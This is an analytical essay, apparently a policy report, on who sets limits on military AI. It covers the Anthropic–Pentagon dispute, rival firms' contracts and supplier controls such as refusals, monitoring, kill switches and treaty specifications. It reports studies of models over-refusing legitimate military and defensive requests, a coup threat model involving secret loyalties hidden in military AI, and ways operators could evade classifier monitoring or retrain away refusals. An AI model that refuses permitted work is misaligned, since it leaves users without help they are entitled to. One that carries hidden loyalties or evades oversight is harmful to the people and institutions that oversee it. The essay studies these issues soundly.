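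A supplier may forbid a use because its product is unreliable or because it objects on grounds of conscience. The customer can challenge the first kind of limit with test results, and the supplier should drop it once the product is good enough, but test results cannot settle an objection of conscience. Concerns about reliability also justify fewer limits than suppliers may think, because suppliers know their own component better than the system it goes into. The firm that makes the patrol system's classifier knows that the classifier performs badly at dusk, but may not know that the army has added a heat sensor to compensate.

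Opponents argue that such limits give private executives a say in battle. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. An exception that required a phone call would often come too late to strike a moving launcher.

Suppliers can answer that a limit fixed before the sale is not a veto over an operation, because the buyer knows about it and can go elsewhere. The strength of this answer depends on the market. If several firms sell comparable models without the limit, the army loses little, but the limit then affects only who supplies the weapon, not whether it is built. If every capable firm insists on the same limit, a handful of companies have made national policy. The buyer also needs time to switch. In March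 2026 the Pentagon gave its own organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Putting the law above every party

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should serve the people they work for only within the law. They define agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. A law-following agent would refuse to violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever instructed it to. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and will break the law for them.

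Older proposals for law-abiding machines had programmers translate a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer the only way, because language models can already read laws written in ordinary language and reason about them. They would place legal duties directly on AI agents, a step they compare to the invention of the corporation as a legal person.

Armies already require soldiers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, and a ruler who wants to commit a large-scale crime needs many people who will not refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how, if machines replaced these people, a head of state with an army of machines loyal only to him could seize power without first winning over officers and soldiers. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against such misuse and want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several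 independent providers.

They also worry that the head of an AI company might build a secret loyalty into military robots, which could pass every security test and later take part in a coup. On this account, it is unsafe for either a state or a company to have complete control over such machines. A machine that follows the law offers some protection from both, provided someone other than its maker can inspect it.

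One objection is that laws need interpretation, so somebody has to choose the reading that goes into the machine. If the ministry chooses, the arrangement looks much like state control. If the developer does, the supplier can in effect set its own limits on how the machine is used. States also disagree about what some of the rules require. In combat, a machine that refuses a lawful order may cause deaths on its own side.

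A defender can answer by restricting refusal to clear cases that need no subtle interpretation, such as an order to shoot prisoners or arrest the members of a parliament. In doubtful cases, the machine could return the decision to a commander with a legal adviser. The officials who chose the built-in reading of the law could also publish it, so that legislators and courts could object before anyone relied on it. This would leave most targeting decisions to people, because few orders in an ordinary campaign are flagrantly illegal, but it would preserve the refusals that matter most in a coup.

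A contract for "any lawful use" is compatible on paper with a machine that follows the law. Hegseth demanded access to Anthropic's models for every "LAWFUL purpose". But under such a contract, only the customer's own officials check whether a use is lawful, whereas a law-following machine would check as well.

### The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security users, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for this work were looser than those for the public and permitted, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Lin's order notes that the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility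 clearance while those prohibitions were in place and recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before March 2026.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Amodei and Michael kept exchanging drafts by email, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

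Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until five o'clock on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep compromised technology out of government systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

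Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values, and that the technology could not safely perform others.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and told every firm doing business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

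Michael set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed an approval role in operations and become hostile in the press, and that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He feared that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour during combat. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

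Hegseth had relied on two statutes that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

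### Two rulings a month apart

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Undisputed evidence showed that a deployed model does not change, that its maker cannot access it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. The government still feared that Anthropic might poison a future version, but Lin found no evidence for this beyond a loss of trust. She concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them.

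On 25 September the D.C. Circuit decided the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the Pentagon's favour by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, gave three reasons why the Pentagon could doubt that Claude would perform as needed: Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford, 2026).

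| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on military procurement of national-security systems | Section 4713, from a 2018 act covering federal agencies |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
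| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to the company | None beforehand, and no urgency to excuse this | Prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |
| Outcome | The designation and the wider bans are unlawful | The exclusion stands |

Both courts could be right about what the statutes mean. A firm that openly insists on contract terms is hardly an adversary planning sabotage, but a law about manipulation by "any person" might cover it. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had stressed before the second ruling that the two designations were "distinct agency actions". The rulings are also compatible in practice. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but it cannot forbid those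 contractors to use Claude for unrelated business, and other agencies cannot enforce the president's ban.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on motive. Lin had more to consider, including the president's post and a boycott that the government conceded had no basis in the statute. But she held that the designation before her was itself retaliatory, and it grew out of the same quarrel in the same week. That weakens the argument that the boycott was retaliation and the narrower exclusion was a disagreement about terms.

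They also disagree about what went wrong with Claude. Lin discussed one case of refused requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In Lin's account, the overseas dispute amounted to a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Anthropic took no action to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

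Katsas's worry that a model might refuse at a bad moment is reasonable for any language model, but it is a weaker argument against the two prohibitions, because Lin found that they were purely contractual, with no technical enforcement. Removing them from the contract would not change how the model behaves. A supplier could sign an "any lawful use" clause and still deliver a model that refuses a lawful request, or keep its prohibitions and deliver a model that never refuses.

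Neither court decided who ought to set limits on military AI. Lin took it as undisputed that the Pentagon may choose its vendors, so she did not give suppliers a right to sell on their own terms. The D.C. Circuit came closer to endorsing state control. Its majority held that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*), but this concerned the risks of using a product. The judges did not hold that a supplier must provide a model for every lawful purpose. Hegseth's threat to compel supply under the Defense Production Act would have tested that question, but he never carried it out. Neither court ruled on whether Claude was reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

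On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

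Other suppliers have reason to watch the Anthropic case. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what may count as a supply-chain risk. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A firm negotiating with the Pentagon can reasonably conclude that it may lose more than the contract if it insists on a limit.

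### What the rival firms accepted

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement and published part of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also kept control of its safety software and confined the models to the cloud, so they would not run on the weapons themselves. After criticism, it added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

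The prohibition on directing weapons depends on the government's own rules, so it might narrow if the Pentagon relaxed its directive. OpenAI says it would not, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when the parties signed. A court might agree, since the contract gives the directive's date, but nobody has tested this. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safety arrangements "safety theater".

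According to press reports, Google agreed in April 2026 to let the government use its models for "any lawful government purpose." The contract reportedly states that the models are not intended for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but also denies Google any right to veto lawful operational decisions. The statement of intended use can therefore guide officials, but it gives Google little to rely on if they ignore it.

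According to press reports in February, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted all lawful uses on classified systems and set no comparable limits of its own, leaving the decision entirely to the state. Google stated its preferences but kept no veto, and OpenAI wrote existing public rules into a private contract. Of the four companies, only Anthropic held to prohibitions that would apply even where the government's rules did not, and it lost the work.

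If the army wanted something its supplier opposed, xAI's reported terms would make no difference. OpenAI's terms would matter if the Pentagon tried to break its own rules, or if it changed those rules and a court read the contract as OpenAI does.

### The patrol system without its radio link

Suppose the patrol system's munition is circling near a launcher when the radio link fails. The commander's orders permit a strike, but the terms set by the AI company that supplied the language model require a person to approve each strike, and nobody has approved this one. If the munition waits ten minutes for the link to return, the launcher can drive almost 7 km.

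If the state decides, an "any lawful use" contract would contain no approval requirement, and the army would have chosen the setting for a lost link before take-off. The munition then attacks unless the government's own policy requires a human decision, in which case it waits. Either way, the commander can plan around a known behaviour. The drawback is that if the munition's seeker mistakes a mobile crane for a launcher, the company that might have insisted on a human check would have had no power to do so.

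If the supplier's limit prevails, the munition holds fire and the launcher may escape. The army accepted this when it bought the model. It cannot get an exception at the last moment, because the company's approval could not reach the munition. But it may be unclear whether the terms forbid the strike, since the language model only proposed the launcher as a target and the munition found it with its own seeker. The AI company might say that its model had helped to carry out an unapproved strike, and the army might reply that the model had only given advice. A prohibition on *directing* weapons, like the one OpenAI published, might not cover this strike. If the terms exist only in the contract, the munition will follow its settings even where they conflict with the terms, and the company may never learn that the strike took place.

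Putting the law above every party leaves some of their conflicts unresolved. A launcher is a military objective, so attacking it without a fresh approval need not be unlawful, and breaking a supplier's terms is not a war crime. O'Keefe and colleagues' core of constitutional and criminal law would not require the munition to enforce a private contract. The law would restrict the attack if the launcher stopped beside a bus full of civilians. The munition would then have to hold fire unless it, or someone in contact with it, could establish that the expected harm would not be excessive. With the link down, the munition has only its own seeker, which recognises nothing but launchers. A munition that put the law first would therefore have to abandon the attack whenever it could not identify what was around its target, even though its orders allowed the strike.

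When the road is empty, the army and the supplier still disagree. The army could settle this before the mission by accepting the wait, negotiating an exception for lost links or buying a different model. If it does none of these, whoever sets the munition's default for a lost link makes the decision, and that may be a technician who has never seen the contract.

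## How suppliers and exporting states build limits into what they sell

Suppliers and states that export weapons can build the terms of a contract into the product, so that even a technician who has never seen the contract may have to follow them. They can also keep some control after delivery, for instance by running part of the system on their own computers.

Suppose somebody far from the battlefield wants a person to approve every strike by the patrol system. The table lists six ways to bring this about, roughly in order of how hard they would be for the army to get around.

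| Means | In the patrol system | How the army could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The licence forbids strikes without approval | Ignore the clause |
| Monitoring | The AI company reads records of what users ask its model | Keep the records secret |
| Trained refusal | The language model declines to propose a target if nobody will review it | Leave that fact out of the request |
| Software limit | The munition's software waits for an approval message | Alter or replace the software |
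| Withdrawal of service | The AI company closes the army's account after a violation | Buy another model |
| Hardware lock | The warhead cannot arm until it receives a code | Take the munition apart and rebuild the circuit |

The AI company controls only its language model. The arms manufacturer would have to build any check into the munition itself, perhaps because the exporting state demanded it.

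### Promises in a contract

Contract terms do not change the weapon, so they do not make it less reliable. They can also cover matters that no sensor could detect, such as the customer's purpose. But they depend on the customer keeping a promise, and on the supplier finding out if the customer breaks it.

The United States gave Ukraine military aid on the condition that Ukraine not use it to attack Russia itself. American officials feared that Ukraine might eventually break this promise, so they modified some of the launchers they sent, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*.

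A contract's limits also depend on its wording. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon rules out "intentional" domestic surveillance, and a former Pentagon official called that word a "get out of jail free card" in The Intercept (2026). Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, had no confidence in the language either, though he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* doubts that a court would accept OpenAI's view that the current rules will keep applying under the contract even if they later change. OpenAI says it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

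Outsiders can rarely judge such terms because they cannot read them. The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026) notes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that many of the pages are heavily redacted.

### Watching how the customer uses the product

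A supplier that runs its model on servers it controls can look for violations itself. OpenAI says it will run classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses) and keep security-cleared engineers involved so that it can independently verify that the Pentagon respects its limits. In daily use, the classifiers apply OpenAI's interpretation of the terms. An operator could still divide a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless, or do the sensitive part on another system. The classifiers can make the service less reliable only if they block requests as well as flag them, because blocking can fail in the same ways as a refusal.

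Military customers have strong reasons to keep suppliers from seeing how their products are used. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and Microsoft faced a similar limit in 2025 because of its own privacy commitments.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) says the company's standard terms prohibit this use. Microsoft announced a formal review nine days after the article and hired an outside law firm.

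According to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), the reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's files. These records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith, Microsoft's president, thanked the newspaper because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not get. A supplier that promises not to look at its customer's data may therefore have to rely on leaks to enforce its terms, and information about a small classified programme may never leak.

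### Refusals in the model

A model's refusals apply the developer's intention in every conversation, even those the developer cannot see. But the model usually has only the text to go on, so it cannot check who is asking, and it may react to alarming words instead of to what the user wants to do.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found both problems when people defending computer networks asked models for help. Models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests for help making a system harder to attack. They also refused more often when users said they had authorisation, perhaps because people trying to trick a model often say the same. Telling a model that a commander has approved a request might not help a soldier either.

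Two studies measured refusals of legitimate military questions and got very different results. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) used questions that American veterans had written without AI help. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions based on passages from American military rules. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a third test, in which models were asked to help break humanitarian law, for example by targeting civilians.

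| Test | Requests | Models | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| FitzGerald and colleagues | 221 realistic questions, chosen as likely to provoke refusal | 31 public models | 26 to 98 per cent |
| Johns and colleagues | 519 questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and ethics | 21 | At most 1.7 per cent |
| Test in *The Law-Following AI Framework* | 322 requests for help with violations | 8 | Over 90 per cent for most models |

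FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, a firm that makes military models, and they argue for models that never refuse. They selected questions that models were likely to refuse, so their figures do not show how often a soldier would meet a refusal in ordinary work. Johns and colleagues instead screened out violent wording and asked models only to pick the right rule, not to help with an attack. A few models still refused questions containing terms like "engage" or "hostile intent".

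The veterans' questions are closer to what an army would want to know before buying. DeepSeek R1 answered 67 per cent of them and GPT 5.2 answered 4 per cent. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42 per cent with its reasoning mode off and 83 per cent with it on, so a customer who turns reasoning on to get better answers may get many more refusals. Suppliers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

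High refusal rates for unlawful requests are by themselves weak evidence that a model distinguishes lawful requests from unlawful ones, because a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. To show that refusals depend on the law, a tester would have to give the same model pairs of requests that differ only in whether the act is lawful, and none of the three tests did this.

A refusal can also do harm in the patrol system. Suppose a report describes wounded people, explosions and a field hospital near a launcher. If the language model refuses to summarise it because of the violent content, the operator misses the one warning that should have stopped the strike.

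The Pentagon has tried to use contracts to get around suppliers' limits. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) published an updated version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003. OpenAI was to deliver, among other things, "Mission Models", which the document defines as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 that day.

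OpenAI replied that it "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" It said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon had removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew that confirmation within hours, and days later said it was not the final version. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Pentagon spokesman said that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. Neither side had produced the correct version when the article appeared. In the February contract for classified networks, the section with the same heading is entirely blacked out.

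It is unclear whether OpenAI accepted the clause, but its explanation implies that the Pentagon asked for it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks the phrase probably means few or no safeguards. It could also mean a model that stops refusing ordinary military questions, which the veterans' test suggests is a reasonable thing to want. The published definition does not separate the two, since it counts refusing to help with a war crime the same as refusing to explain a mine. OpenAI has said publicly that it will not give the Pentagon models without safety training.

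Customers who have a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can retrain it to stop refusing requests. A supplier that relies on refusals to limit use therefore has a reason to keep the model on its own servers.

### Limits on place and function

Software can also make a product stop working in certain places, at certain speeds or with certain ammunition. Such a limit compares a position or a serial number with a stored value. This makes it more predictable than a system that interprets requests and refuses some of them, but also much cruder.

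OpenAI's cloud-only rule limits where the model runs. It should keep the model from steering a munition after the link fails, but it would not stop a model in the cloud from proposing the patrol system's target before take-off.

The best-known example of a limit on function is the HIMARS rocket launchers that the United States sent to Ukraine. In late 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had altered them so that they could not fire ATACMS, a missile with a range of up to 300 km. The rockets supplied with the launchers reached about 70 km. The United States was not supplying ATACMS at the time, but eight other countries had them, and the change would have stopped Ukraine from using missiles it got elsewhere. The American government imposed the limit because it feared that long-range strikes would widen the war.

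The Pentagon refused to discuss how it configures weapons for allies. The War Zone could not establish whether the change was in the software or the hardware, or how easily anyone could reverse it. Gustav Gressel, an analyst at the European Council on Foreign Relations, said in DW's *Why is the US sending 'downgraded' weaponry to Ukraine?* (2023) that the United States could undo it. There is no public evidence that Ukrainian crews got around it.

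The United States also sent M777 howitzers without satellite navigation and the computers that go with it, partly because it worried that Russia might capture and study the equipment. Ukraine got around this by fitting its own systems, including artillery software called GIS Arta. Leaving out a part is a weak limit when the user can buy or make a replacement.

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, gave a private company similar influence. On the night of 16 September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. According to witnesses cited in Euromaidan Press' *UP*, the drones lost their connection 70 km from the target. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, denied switching anything off and said he had refused an emergency request from Ukraine to activate coverage as far as Sevastopol. Agreeing, he said, would have made SpaceX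 "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had cut the coverage, but later corrected this to say that the Ukrainians had only thought they had coverage at Sevastopol (Snopes, 2023).

The witnesses' account does not establish when the coverage limit was set, because a drone that crosses the edge of a coverage area loses its connection abruptly whether the limit was set a month earlier or a minute earlier. If Musk's version is right, the limit worked as intended, and the failure was that the people planning the attack did not know where it was.

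Early in 2026 Ukraine stood to benefit from such a limit. Starlink was never officially on sale in Russia, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how Russian troops got around the sales restrictions by obtaining terminals through third countries and registering them to front men, and eventually mounted them on attack drones. By 31 January Starlink was blocking terminals that moved faster than 90 km/h, according to The Insider, and two days later Ukraine's defence minister announced a "whitelist" that would disconnect every unregistered terminal.

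Russian troops reported mass disruption on 5 February. An adviser to the Ukrainian ministry said that their units had "lost all control", although he had an obvious interest in saying so. According to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*, he also admitted that some Ukrainian units had trouble because they had not registered their terminals in time, since a whitelist blocks unregistered terminals no matter which side is using them.

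### Withdrawing a service

A supplier can stop providing something the customer needs, such as storage, satellite coverage, software updates or data. The operator cannot override this, but the customer may find a replacement. By the time the supplier acts, the use it objects to has usually already happened.

On 25 September 2025 Smith told Microsoft's staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit, the signals-intelligence Unit 8200, planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. If it did, Microsoft's decision ended only the company's own part in the surveillance.

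Losing satellite coverage during an attack is a more immediate problem. A Reuters investigation, republished by Insurance Journal (2025), cites three people who said that Musk ordered engineers to cut Starlink in areas including Kherson in late September 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake territory there. According to the report, the order disrupted the offensive and damaged Kyiv's trust in the service. SpaceX called the reporting "inaccurate", as dev.ua notes. Musk allegedly removed coverage around Kherson from troops who already had it, unlike in the episode near Crimea that month, when he says he declined to extend coverage.

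Governments can withhold data in the same way. In 2025 the Pentagon set up a review of Ukrainian strikes into Russia with American missiles. The review also covered the British Storm Shadow because that missile relies on American targeting data, according to The Kyiv Independent. The United States could therefore block a Ukrainian strike with a missile that Britain had supplied. It later relaxed the restriction, according to a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima.

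### Locks in the hardware

Permissive action links are locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in Europe, some of which were in the hands of allied forces. The locks let the president prevent the use of a weapon thousands of kilometres away, even if the people holding it want to use it. Later versions stop accepting codes after a few wrong attempts. Someone with enough time and skill might still take the weapon apart, but a crew could not do so during a crisis.

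The drawback is that a legitimate order fails if the code does not arrive. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command disliked this risk so much that for years it set the code for a similar lock on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, the lock worked but restrained nobody, because the organisation it was supposed to restrain chose the code.

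A code lock suits nuclear weapons because there are comparatively few of them and a president is supposed to decide on each use. It suits the patrol system's munition less well, because a launcher may drive off before the code arrives and an army that buys thousands of munitions would have to distribute and protect thousands of codes. The lock would also check only that an authorised person had sent the code, so it would not prevent a strike on a bus. A contract can set finer limits, such as a ban on "intentional" surveillance, but that ban is nearly impossible to enforce. A lock is easy to enforce but can do little more than allow or block use.

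### Points of failure and leverage

Military users object that a limit someone can change remotely gives that person power over their operations and gives the enemy something to attack. The supplier may go bankrupt, change its mind or come under pressure from another government. Its server may fail, or an intruder may alter the whitelist. Pentagon officials made the argument about power over operations in their dispute with Anthropic, but Ukraine's experience with Starlink supports it better than anything in that dispute. Arms Control Wonk's *Pentagon Blocks Ukraine Strikes* concludes that American allies should build their own means of targeting.

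Some critics object even to limits that work perfectly. Gressel argued that war is "too complex and too chaotic to be micromanaged", and that each restriction gave Vladimir Putin reason to think he might win by waiting. Stephen Blank, of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, pointed out that Russia could mass equipment near the border and fire without fearing a counterattack. Exporters reply that they bear part of the risk if the war spreads, and that if they could not limit a launcher, they might not supply it at all. Their judgement of that risk can change, however. Towards the end of his term, President Biden approved ATACMS strikes inside Russia, which his administration had earlier taken steps to prevent.

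Many limits do not need remote control, so the fear of it does not apply to them. A manufacturer can build in a restriction before delivery, tell the buyer exactly what it is, and keep no means of changing it afterwards, so the buyer can test it and plan around it. The supplier cannot use such a limit as leverage during a battle, but nobody can remove it quickly if it turns out to be wrong.

A military that relies on a company's service would still depend on that company if the limits were removed, because the company could stop running the service. Ukraine needed Starlink whether or not SpaceX restricted where it worked. Fortune (2023) reports that SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company could restrict Ukraine's military use of Starlink and had already done so, but did not explain how. The secrecy may be worse for a commander than the restriction, because a crew that knows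 where its connection will end can choose another route or weapon before it sets out.

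## Turning treaties and orders into engineering requirements

Crews and engineers both need limits to be stated precisely, so that crews can plan around them and engineers can build them into weapons. Unlike a general instruction to spare civilians, an instruction not to strike within 500 m of a set of coordinates gives a programmer something to measure. However, it may protect the wrong place.

Lawyers distinguish rules with fixed thresholds from standards. A threshold, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, defines a violation in advance, so a manufacturer can test a product against it before delivery. A standard names a quality, such as driving with due care, and someone judges each case as it arises. Standards can cover situations that nobody foresaw, but a simple machine can apply one only after someone has converted it into thresholds, which will sometimes give the wrong answer.

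### Treaties that contain specifications

Anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery may go on killing people long after the fighting has moved elsewhere. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, officially *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), therefore limits how long such mines may last. Manufacturers must design them so that no more than 10 per cent fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it permanently, for instance when its battery runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

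For a field of 5,000 activated mines, this means:

- At most 500 may fail to destroy themselves in the first 30 days.
- At most 5 may still work as mines after 120 days.

Together, the two limits also restrict how often the backup may fail. If 500 mines are left after 30 days and none destroys itself late, the backup may fail on only 5 of them, or 1 per cent. A manufacturer whose self-destruction mechanism failed on only 1 per cent of mines could use a backup that failed on 10 per cent of those mines. Testing the backup separately could be misleading, however, because the same defect might damage both mechanisms.

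Even these limits leave engineers to decide how many mines to test and what level of confidence to require, because the protocol specifies neither. The limits apply to the design, so a particular minefield can exceed them by chance. If one mine in a thousand stays live on average, a field of 5,000 will contain more than five live mines about 38 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident of meeting the 120-day limit, a manufacturer would have to test about 3,000 mines without a failure. For the 30-day limit, 29 would be enough.

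The protocol is less strict about other mines, such as those meant for vehicles, which need self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible" when an army delivers them remotely. A government can always argue about what was feasible, so an inspector would find a breach of this rule harder to prove than a breach of the 10 per cent limit for anti-personnel mines.

An anti-personnel mine that meets every specification can still kill a farmer ten days after it is laid. The protocol relies on standards to govern where and when mines are laid. It forbids placing them where the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" and requires all feasible precautions. Its default for uncertain cases is more useful to an engineer. If there is doubt whether a house, school or place of worship is serving the enemy's military effort, the army must presume that it is not. A programmer can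 build in that presumption but has to ask how much doubt triggers it.

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) uses a list of features instead of a failure rate. It bans munitions that scatter explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each. A munition falls outside the definition if it has all of the following features:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
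- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

A munition with nine 5 kg submunitions could be exempt from the ban, but adding a tenth or leaving out one of the electronic features would make it prohibited. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* gives the example of a munition that has fewer than ten submunitions but is still prohibited by the convention because they cannot detect a single target.

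According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cluster munitions*, the definition was meant to leave out sensor-fused munitions, which had infrared sensors, higher reliability and few submunitions. But reliability is not one of the five features the exemption requires. A munition whose self-destruction mechanism often failed could have all five, although a lawyer might object that it defeated the exemption's stated purpose of avoiding the risks from unexploded submunitions. The exemption also requires each submunition to be able to detect a single object, but not to distinguish a tank from a bus.

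An inspector can check most of these features by opening one munition and reading its design documents, whereas checking a failure rate takes many tests. But a failure rate measures what matters to people living nearby and lets the manufacturer choose the mechanism. The patrol system's army can likewise require a second clock in every munition, or require that no more than one munition in a thousand stays armed after the two-hour mission.

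Governments may then translate the treaty again, into national law. Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) keeps all five features but exempts a munition "designed to contain" fewer than ten submunitions, whereas the treaty's exemption depends on how many each munition contains.

### No-strike lists

Armed forces have long had to translate the law for their own staff. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a US military instruction, describes how to record protected places in a database. Each type of facility has a five-digit code: 43410 for hospitals, 43420 for medical clinics, 75300 for civilian refugee camps. Searching a country for the codes of protected facilities produces a first version of the no-strike list. Each entry gives at least a name, an identification number, coordinates and the method used to obtain them.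 Analysts should also outline the site, because planners can't see where a large hospital's wards end from a single point in the middle.

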